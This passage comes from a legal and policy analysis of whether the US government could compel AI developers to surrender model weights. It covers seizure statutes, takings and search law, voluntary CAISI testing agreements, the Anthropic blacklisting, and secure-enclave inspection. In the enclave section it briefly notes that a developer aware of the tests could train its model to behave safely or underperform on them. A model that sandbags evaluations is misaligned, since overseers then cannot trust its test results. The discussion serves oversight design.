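| Selective Service Act, section 18 | President's finding that national security requires prompt delivery | No | Articles or materials for the armed forces; the plant if the company refuses | Ordering power delegated in 1991; no known plant seizure |
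| 10 U.S.C. 4882 | War, or imminent war | No | Products or materials; the plant if the company refuses | Earlier version used against Smith & Wesson, 1918 |
| Communications Act, section 706 (radio) | War, threat of war, disaster or other national emergency | No | Use or control of radio stations and certain devices | Radio stations, 1941 |
| Communications Act, section 706 (wire) | War or threat of war | No | Use or control of wire facilities and their equipment | Added in 1942 for the Second World War |
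| Defense Production Act, Title II | Immediate defense need, with no other way to meet it | No | Equipment, supplies, materials and facilities | Lapsed in 1953 |

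## Constitutional limits and compensation

Even if a statute clearly covered model weights, a developer could raise constitutional objections to an order for them. The Constitution limits what the President can do without Congress, requires payment for property the government takes, and restricts searches and compelled speech. These protections are most useful before the developer delivers a copy, because the developer's main remedy afterwards is money.

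### Presidential power with and without a statute

The leading case on presidential seizures is still the 1952 steel ruling, which the Supreme Court decided 6–3. Later courts have relied mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who voted with the majority. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about the subject:

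- If Congress has authorized the action, the President's power is at its greatest. Courts would presume that a seizure under a statute was valid, and the challenger would have to persuade them otherwise.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President must rely on his own authority, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The outcome then depends heavily on events.
- If the action conflicts with what Congress has expressed or implied, the President's power is "at its lowest ebb".

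Jackson thought the steel seizure conflicted with the will of Congress, because Congress had already set procedures for seizing property and Truman had followed none of them. One of those procedures, in section 18 of the Selective Service Act, still lets the government take over a plant that refuses a compulsory order.

An order for weights under Title I of the DPA or under section 18 would have Congress's support if the statute covered weights, so the dispute would be mainly about the statute's wording. If the President instead sent agents to copy a model and cited only his duty to defend the country, the developer would argue that he was evading the conditions in section 18 and that Congress had let the DPA's requisition power lapse. The government could reply that a lapse isn't a prohibition, but the developer has the better argument because several seizure statutes remain in force, each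 with its own conditions.

The President's role as Commander in Chief wouldn't make the order lawful. Jackson wrote that it is not "a military prerogative, without support of law, to seize persons or property", even if the armed forces need them. He would have given the President much more latitude to direct troops against a foreign enemy, but an order directed at an American company's servers is a domestic matter.

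### What the tariff ruling means for older statutes

The Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA, the emergency sanctions law, does not authorize tariffs. The President had relied on the power the statute gives him to "regulate" importation. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett also invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for extraordinary powers. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough, so the discussion of the doctrine did not have a majority. Earlier majorities have applied the doctrine, including the one that rejected President Biden's plan to cancel $430 billion in student loans.

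Roberts pointed out that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century, and that the economic stakes were enormous. A developer could make a similar historical argument, since no publicly known order has ever compelled delivery of model weights. The economic argument would be harder to make, because the government claimed the tariffs would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion, and the stakes of an order for one company's model would be far smaller. A program to collect every frontier model would look more like a major question.

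The government would probably ask for a national security exception to the doctrine. Roberts refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. He also rejected one for foreign affairs, but his reasoning depended on the Constitution giving the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone. He accepted that Congress may want to give the President flexibility in national security matters. The three dissenters would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine. A developer therefore can't assume that five justices would use it against a defense order.

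The reasoning that all six justices in the majority joined may be more useful to a developer. They noted that when Congress authorizes tariffs, it does so explicitly and sets limits. Similarly, section 18 explicitly lets the President "take immediate possession" of a plant, whereas neither IEEPA nor the DPA's inspection power explicitly authorizes taking possession of a company's product. The majority also rejected the argument that a power to compel or prohibit imports must include anything less drastic. By the same logic, the Commerce Department couldn't justify keeping a copy of a model merely by showing that it could have banned the model's export.

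The ruling is less helpful against Title I of the DPA. The Supreme Court contrasted IEEPA with a trade law that lets the President take whatever action "he deems necessary" to adjust imports, and described that language as sweeping. Title I similarly lets the President allocate materials on whatever conditions he deems necessary. The government can argue that Congress meant to give him broad discretion, though it would still have to show that taking a copy of the weights counts as allocation.

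### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. Congress later let the EPA disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' applications.

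The Court held that trade secrets are property if state law treats them as such, but the result depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute promised confidentiality, so breaking that promise could be a taking. After 1978 the statute specified how the agency might use the data, and Monsanto chose to submit it in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, so that use was not a taking. Monsanto also had no claim over data it had submitted before 1972. There was no explicit promise of confidentiality then, and a general law making it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets was not enough to support a claim.

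A developer has a stronger claim to compensation if it delivers weights under a compulsory order than if it sends them to an agency for voluntary testing. A developer that volunteers its weights should get a written promise that the agency will keep them confidential and use them only for the test.

It is harder to say whether the government would owe compensation under a licensing law that required developers to submit weights before selling a model. The government would compare the law to the post-1978 pesticide rules. Developers would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court required payment for raisins that growers had to hand over to the government and refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit. But the Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides, and a frontier model is arguably more like the pesticides.

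The government often doesn't have to pay for property it holds as evidence. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), a federal appeals court denied compensation to an innocent drug distributor after prosecutors kept its products until they expired. A developer whose weights were held as evidence might face the same result, although it would have a better claim if an agency used the model for its own work.

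Developers can bring takings claims in the Court of Federal Claims, usually within six years. These claims are for lawful takings. If officials had no authority to take the weights, the better remedy is a court order to stop them. The appeals court that reviews takings claims has relaxed this requirement and can allow compensation when officials misread the law while doing their normal jobs. A developer may still have to argue in one court that the government's order was illegal and in another that the government owes it money for a valid taking.

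### A hypothetical valuation

Suppose a developer's model is worth $12 billion on the day the government demands it. All figures here are invented and represent expected profits after running costs, discounted to present value.

| Source of value | Before the order | Confidential government copy | Copy that leaks | Exclusive control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales to federal agencies | $1 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
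| Sales to everyone else | $9 billion | $9 billion | $2 billion | 0 |
| Head start on the next model | $2 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | 0 |
| Value left | $12 billion | $11 billion | $3 billion | 0 |
| Loss | – | $1 billion | $9 billion | $12 billion |

If the government takes a confidential copy, the developer loses $1 billion because federal agencies no longer need to buy hosted access, but it keeps its other customers. The government might argue that it owes little or nothing, because *Monsanto* valued a trade secret by the advantage it gives over competitors, and no competitor has the weights. The developer would reply that the same opinion treated the right to exclude others as central to a trade secret, and that the government has taken that right for itself.

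The $1 billion also leaves out the risk of a leak. If the developer thought there was a 5% chance of one, its expected additional loss would be 5% of $8 billion, or $400 million, so it would want at least $1.4 billion to sell such a copy willingly. The government would probably dispute both the probability and the damage.

If the copy leaks, anyone with suitable hardware can offer a rival service. The developer keeps $2 billion in sales to customers who value its support and reliability, but it loses half its head start because competitors can also study the weights.

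A leak does far more damage than a confidential copy, but the developer may have more trouble getting compensated for it. The Tucker Act, the law that allows most takings suits, excludes tort claims such as negligence. To win a takings claim, the developer would have to show that the leak was a direct or probable result of the government's decision to take the weights, and the government would argue that the thief caused it. The developer could sue for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but that law exempts many decisions that involve policy judgment, which might include how much to spend on security.

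If the government takes exclusive control of the weights, the developer loses the whole $12 billion, even if nobody else ever sees the file. This is the clearest taking of the three. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court required the government to pay for the lost value of a laundry's customer routes, as well as for the use of its plant, after the Army took over the business during the Second World War. A developer could use that case to claim the value of the customers it lost. The government would argue that competitors' new models would soon have taken many of them anyway.

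Compensation also wouldn't cover every loss from a government examination. The Supreme Court said in a footnote that a company has no takings claim for sales it loses because disclosure reveals its product's harmful side effects. If officials tested a model and truthfully announced that it helped people make weapons, the developer would bear the resulting loss of sales.

### Government use of patents and copyrights

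Section 1498 of title 28 provides a separate route to compensation. According to GovInfo's *Patent and copyright cases*, if the government uses a patented invention without a license, the patent owner can sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The owner can't use the patent to stop the government, or a contractor working for it with its consent, from using the invention.

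A developer might have patented some of the methods that make its model run efficiently. If an agency seized the model and ran it, section 1498 would let the agency use those methods and pay for them later, even if it hired a cloud company to do the work. But the section does not require a developer to deliver its weights, which are secret, unlike methods described in a public patent.

The section doesn't mention trade secrets, so a claim for the weights themselves would normally be a takings claim. If copyright also protected the weights, the developer could seek compensation for its actual losses, or at least the minimum statutory damages. For an eligible owner, that minimum is currently $750 per work, which is negligible compared with the value of a frontier model.

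### Searches and review before compliance

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Los Angeles once required hotel operators to show guest records to any police officer who asked, and police could arrest those who refused. SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* records that the Supreme Court struck down this rule 5–4 in 2015 because operators had no chance to have a demand reviewed before complying.

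Under *Patel*, a company must have a chance to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, before it can be punished for refusing an inspection. This review need not be a full trial, and an ordinary subpoena provides the chance to seek it. If Commerce Department inspectors arrived at a data center and demanded immediate access to the weights under threat of prosecution, the developer would have a strong objection under *Patel*. The inspectors could still get a warrant, or skip the review in an emergency. The Court also said that police who suspected tampering could guard a hotel's records until a hearing, so a judge might order a developer to preserve its weights.

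There is an exception for closely regulated industries. The Court found that hotels did not qualify because, unlike the businesses to which it had applied the exception, they posed no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare" (Los Angeles Times, *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections*, 2015). Officials could argue that a model capable of serious cyberattacks does pose such a risk. But the exception also depends on extensive regulation of the industry, which federal law doesn't yet impose on AI developers. Little thought the ruling had narrowed the exception (*An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*), which is another reason to doubt that it covers AI developers.

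If the government demanded weights through a purchase order under the DPA, it would also argue that it was buying a product, not conducting a search. The developer could respond that compelled delivery is a seizure, but a court might find the seizure reasonable if the developer was paid and had a chance to challenge the order.

### Forced retraining and free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people express views they reject. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws restricting how social media companies moderated posts, the Supreme Court said that some choices about which posts to show are protected expression. A developer could argue that training a model involves similar choices. Under that argument, ordering a company to remove a model's trained refusal to help with mass surveillance would force the company to replace its own values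 with the government's.

Rozenshtein calls the question unsettled and notes that several justices in *Moody* were skeptical about extending the principle. Justice Barrett, for example, asked whether a human had made an expressive choice if a company left decisions about hateful posts to an AI tool. Some of a model's refusals are also closer to safety features than opinions, since a filter that blocks instructions for making nerve gas does not obviously express a view.

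The government could also argue that nobody would mistake a classified military system's answers for the developer's opinions. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a speech claim by law schools that objected to hosting military recruiters, partly because the schools remained free to criticize the military. A developer's best reply is that the schools only had to let recruiters in, whereas its engineers would have to create the new behavior.

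The compelled-speech claim is much weaker against an order to deliver existing weights, because the developer would not have to change the model or write anything new. If government engineers then removed the safeguards, the developer might have a property claim, but the government would not have compelled it to speak.

### Deference to national security claims

Courts defer more to officials' assessments of danger than to their interpretations of statutes. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market, and gave considerable weight to the government's predictions about how China might use Americans' data. Judges would probably also hesitate to reject an official finding that a model could help a foreign military, especially if the evidence was classified.

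Courts have less reason to defer to the executive branch on whether "materials" in the Defense Production Act includes model weights than on whether a model is dangerous. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. Officials may still have more latitude when the statute itself gives the President discretion, as Title I of the Act does. A developer would therefore have a stronger case arguing that Congress never authorized the order than arguing that its model is harmless.

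Secrecy could also obstruct a later suit for payment. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies and the Pentagon disputed who was responsible for the failure of a stealth aircraft project. The Supreme Court held that state secrets prevented courts from fairly resolving a central defense, and it left the parties roughly where they had been before the suit. If an agency used a developer's weights in a classified program, the developer might struggle to prove how much the agency had used them.

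### Why money later cannot undo a copy

A developer would probably comply under protest, ask for a temporary restraining order, and sue for compensation if that failed. This approach suits hosted access much better than delivery of a copy, because the developer can restrict hosted access again if it wins.

To get a restraining order, the developer must normally show that it is likely to win, that it would suffer harm a later judgment couldn't repair, and that the restraining order would be fair to both sides and in the public interest. A claim that the government hasn't paid yet is not enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that courts can't block an authorized taking for public use if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. The developer should therefore argue mainly that the government's order is unlawful, and explain why a copy of the weights can't be recalled.

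National security can outweigh even a serious harm. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups had obtained restrictions on the Navy's sonar training in order to protect whales. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions that the Navy challenged, mainly because of the public interest in realistic training. The Pentagon would make a similar argument if it needed a model for an operation already under way.

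The steel case shows how long a dispute can take even when judges act quickly. Truman ordered the seizure on April 8, 1952, and a judge denied the companies a restraining order the next day. Another judge ruled for them on April 29, but higher courts put his order on hold. The government therefore kept the mills until the Supreme Court's decision on June 2, 55 days after the seizure, and the companies then got them back. An agency that held model weights for 55 days could copy them many times, and compliance with a court order to delete every copy would be hard to verify.

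A developer that can't get the whole order suspended could ask to deliver the weights in a way that is easier to reverse. For example, it could give the government an encrypted copy and give the court the key. The government couldn't run the model while the judge decided, but it would already have the file if it won.

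## Voluntary sharing under the threat of compulsion

A developer can challenge an order in court, but the government has obtained most of its access to frontier models by agreement. Judging by the published terms, these agreements let officials use a model, often with its safeguards removed, but don't give them a copy of the weights. Since February 2026, however, the government has blacklisted one developer and restricted its products. Other developers may now be agreeing partly because they fear similar treatment.

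### The testing agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The memoranda gave the institute "access to major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding. Its subtitle described the companies as "handing over" their models, but NIST's announcement does not mention weights or copies.

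The institute became CAISI in 2025. That September, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reported that the company had given testers model versions ranging from "completely unprotected" to fully safeguarded, along with internal documents about its safeguards and the scores that its classifiers gave to each request. Testers could learn what the model was capable of without protection, then measure how much of that the safeguards stopped. They could do all of this through hosted access, and Anthropic wrote of giving them access to its "systems", not of sending them files. OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem* also describes giving CAISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built for security work.

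On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its two older agreements. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards", and that the agreements support testing in classified environments.

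Classified testing is the most likely way for weights to reach the government under these agreements. If the test environment is a government network with no outside connection, someone has to install the model on it. But a developer or cloud company can also run a classified facility, and NIST doesn't specify which kind it means.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. That model had found thousands of software flaws that the software's own makers didn't know about. An early draft would have made government review mandatory, and a later one asked for 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final order, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence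 Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces, sets out a voluntary process:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities and a threshold for calling one a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
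3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The order doesn't define "access". It makes access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property protections. These would be essential if an agency held the weights, but they would also be sensible if it only used a hosted version of a secret model. A developer would need its own contract to enforce such protections in court, because the order creates no legal rights against the government.

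Public release may be delayed by more than the 30 days. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that release typically comes after the period in which only trusted partners have the model. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order has no criteria for choosing those partners.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This means only that officials can't cite section 3 as their authority for such a requirement. It is weaker than Fenwick's reading, which is that the framework can't be turned into mandatory licensing. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the order didn't prevent Commerce from using export controls against Anthropic ten days later.

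### The unpublished framework

Agencies had until August 1 to design the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House announced they had met the deadline but wouldn't disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Officials briefed the industry the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said that only participating companies would get the details.

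Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia took part in the talks, but that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it remained unpublished in mid-October. The public therefore can't check whether the government requests weights under the framework.

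The Congressional Research Service thought participants might face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and test results. It also warned that companies could refuse to take part, and that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems might attract attackers.

### Memorandum 11 and the September accord

On June 5, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which covers using AI as well as testing it. It directs defense and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The systems the agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum also directs officials to help companies secure their data centers, possibly through joint testing and technical support.

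According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum doesn't require companies to supply anything. Wider use on classified networks could put more weights on government machines, as at Los Alamos, but whether that gives the government custody depends on each contract.

The White House accord that six companies signed on September 29 is about how developers govern themselves. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". An auditor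 might examine a model closely, but the reported terms don't give the government access to any models.

| Arrangement | What the government gets | Fewer safeguards? | Weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 memoranda | Access to major new models before and after release | Yes, in Anthropic's case by September 2025 | Not mentioned |
| CAISI agreements announced in May 2026 | Tests before and after release, some in classified environments | Often | Not mentioned, but possible in classified tests |
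| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners | Unknown | Unknown |
| Memorandum 11 | Wider use of frontier models by national security staff | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| September accord | Company promises about auditors, controls and boards | No such term reported | No such term reported |

### Blacklisting a developer that refused

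After Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's contract terms in February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth used two procurement laws to designate the company a supply-chain risk. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers defense purchases. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, lets agencies exclude information technology suppliers and is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

Hegseth announced the decision on February 27 and issued the formal FASCSA determination on March 3. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic had held a $200 million Pentagon contract.

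A designation doesn't give the government access to a model, and this one cut the Pentagon off from models it apparently still wanted. Seventeen former national security officials pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos in a court filing described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The designation works as pressure because it penalizes a developer for refusing, and other developers can see the penalty.

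Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite rulings on the merits. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She held that openly enforcing contractual limits didn't qualify. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

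On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training a model to refuse certain tasks was manipulation even without a bad motive. The Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, concluding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

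Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that under the majority's reading a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had been worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that was open about its restrictions.

The majority's reasoning might also help officials who want custody of weights. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment, but the court still found it significant that the company could train the model and, in theory, push updates. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* interprets the decision as covering suppliers who could deny or limit functions the government considers necessary. A developer can always do that to a model it hosts. An agency could therefore demand a copy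 of the weights as a condition of doing business, and treat a refusal as evidence of supply-chain risk. Nobody has reported such a demand, and a court might decide that declining to sell a copy isn't manipulation.

The FASCSA designation remains in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing by the full appeals court. Its October 13 petition argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) that the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive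 in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether the framework amounts to licensing

James Baker, a former military appeals judge, has pointed out that a legal power can be effective even when the government doesn't use it. A company that expects an order has a reason to agree before it comes, perhaps on better terms. The threat may be more useful to officials than the order, because a court can strike down an order, while a future defense secretary can repeat Hegseth's threat.

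Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that something similar has happened to model releases. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. He thinks that no single step created a licensing system, but that the June export controls were an implicit threat to every developer that followed.

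His best evidence is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 26, two weeks after Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad release. The framework didn't exist yet, so OpenAI was waiting for approval under a process with no published rules.

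Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to a President deciding alone and in secret, because the White House could, for example, choose one political party as a "trusted partner" before an election and exclude the other. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

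Commentators with different politics agree on this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto involuntary preapproval regime, and Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the GPT-5.6 delay.

The government replies that participation is voluntary and helps defend computer systems. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, wrote that the framework covers only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that he thought companies could fit a 30-day review around their other preparations without delaying a release. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

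The cyber defense argument is good. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, hospitals and banks benefit from patching them before attackers get the model. Anthropic chose to give Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations first, before any order suggested it, so a staged release isn't by itself a sign of coercion. But OpenAI had planned a different launch, and its public disappointment suggests that it might have refused if the government couldn't have punished it.

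Conner's case concerns who decides when a model is released, and it doesn't show that anyone has handed over model weights. But a developer that needs officials' approval for its next release may find it harder to refuse a request for a copy of its current model.

### How to tell free agreement from coerced agreement

When police search someone's property by consent, courts consider all the circumstances to decide whether the consent was voluntary, under *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973). In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), the Supreme Court rejected a woman's consent because officers had told her they had a warrant. By analogy, an agreement to deliver weights would be more suspect if officials had first claimed a power they didn't have. A truthful warning about an order they were entitled to issue usually wouldn't make the agreement involuntary. Whether an agreement was voluntary could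 therefore depend on the unsettled limits of the officials' statutory powers, even if they never issue an order.

Courts are stricter about officials' motives in free speech cases. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials can't use threats of regulatory action to make companies punish or suppress speech, though officials can try to persuade companies to do so. The ruling would help a developer threatened over its public criticism more than one that only wanted to keep its product secret.

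Anthropic was giving CAISI unprotected models by September 2025, months before the Pentagon's ultimatum, so the 2026 threats can't explain that access. The clearest change since then is in the government's influence over releases. The testing agreements may have changed too. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the renegotiated versions reflect the administration's priorities, but the announcements don't date the renegotiation or list the changes. Publishing both versions would show whether officials had gained classified testing or copies of weights, or had weakened the companies' rights.

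However, the date of an agreement can be a misleading guide to why a company signed it. The day before CAISI announced its May agreements, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were considering mandatory Pentagon tests for models used by federal, state and local governments. The prospect of a mandate might have encouraged the companies to sign, but they had presumably been negotiating for much longer than a day. Drafts and emails from before the threat would be better evidence than the timing of the report and the announcement.

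Anthropic is the obvious example of a firm that refused the government, but it refused terms for military use, not testing. It had worked with CAISI for more than a year when Hegseth blacklisted it, so cooperating on testing didn't protect it. No developer is publicly known to have declined the August framework, so there is no known case showing how the government would treat one that did.

In a smaller disagreement in the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos Preview to another 70 organizations, partly because it doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve both them and the government, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. On June 2, Anthropic announced an expansion from roughly 50 organizations to 200. This outcome is harder to interpret. If officials still objected and did nothing, it would be evidence that a developer could refuse them,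 but if they had dropped their objection, it shows only that they were willing to negotiate.

On paper, any developer can leave these agreements. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's models on a similar voluntary basis until September, when Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes complaints from British officials about a "protectionist shift" but mentions no penalty. If a developer refused CAISI in the same way and faced no retaliation, that would be good evidence that the American agreements are voluntary too. But if Anthropic withheld the model because it feared another export order from Washington, the British case might be evidence that they are not.

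The right to withdraw also protects a developer much less once the government has the weights, because the developer can't take back a copy the way it can close a tester's account.

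## Inspecting weights on the developer's own systems

Officials could answer many questions about a model by testing it on machines the developer controls. This would leave no government copy to guard or later recall. The Defense Production Act's inspection power might allow officials to compel a visit, though it is less clear that it would allow them to retrain the model. A developer could also agree to a visit. The technical difficulty is that the developer wants to protect its weights and the government may want to protect its tests.

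### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is an isolated computing environment in which examiners can run approved tests on weights without being able to copy them. It can also hide the tests from the developer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that a developer that knew the tests could train its model to behave safely or underperform on them.

The enclave depends on special chips. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing statements. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), even the company that owns the machine can't read the data by examining its memory or disks.

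Attestation, a signed proof of what is running, lets an outsider check the enclave before trusting it. The machine hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the full set of hashes. The outsider supplies a random number that must appear in the signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The outsider then compares the hashes with those of the software both sides agreed to use. Ideally, anyone can rebuild that software from its source code and get the same hashes.

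Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe, so someone has to read the code first. If the agreed program contains a line that sends the weights to an outside address, every hash will match and the weights will still leak.

### One inspection, step by step

Suppose CAISI wants to use classified questions to test whether a new model could plan an attack on a power grid. The procedure below adapts the one Trask and colleagues describe.

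1. **Agree the questions.** The two sides settle which version of the model to test, what the tests may do and who receives the results. The developer provides a mock version of the model so that examiners can write their test code without seeing the real one.
2. **Start the enclave and verify it.** Each side requests an attestation report and checks it independently. This has to happen before anyone loads the weights, because a bad enclave could copy them immediately.
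3. **Load the weights and the tests.** Both travel over encrypted connections. The enclave computes a hash of the weights, which the examiners keep as a record of the file they tested.
4. **Run the approved tests.** The code runs only after both sides have approved it. Either side can black out secret parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
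5. **Filter what leaves.** The enclave might release only scores, or up to 10 megabytes of results. At that rate, removing a 1.56-terabyte model would take 156,000 inspections. A person should still review the results, since a few pages could describe the model's architecture or contain a working attack.
6. **Log and destroy.** Both sides keep a signed log. The enclave shuts down and its memory key disappears, along with any version the examiners retrained. That version could be more dangerous than the original if they had removed its safeguards.

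Both the developer and the government have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because its lowest-level software is secret and its keys support every attestation report. Trask and colleagues reason that a cloud company would need the manufacturer's help to cheat. A developer might worry that the government could pressure an American chipmaker, while officials might worry about a developer that runs its own data center.

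The developer also has to trust that the reviewers of the test code haven't missed a way it could leak the weights. The government has to trust that the developer's code for running the model doesn't alter the answers. The approved list of functions does little to prevent this, because code that sends nothing out can still compute the wrong result.

### Four ways to arrange the access

Behavioral tests examine a model's answers. Other tests examine its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, which may reveal something the answer doesn't. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it further, shows how easily someone could remove its safeguards or bring out a hidden ability.

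| Design | Behavior | Activations | Fine-tuning | Who can see the government's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted testing | Yes | Only through an interface the developer builds | Only through a service the developer offers | The developer |
| Terminal on site | Yes | Yes, if the developer permits it | Yes, on a temporary copy | The developer, if it monitors the machine |
| Confidential computing | Yes, as pilots have shown | Possible, but the results need careful filtering | Possible, with more hardware | Only the examiners, if the enclave is secure |
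| Joint control | If both sides approve | If both sides approve | If both sides approve | Depends on how much the developer insists on reading |

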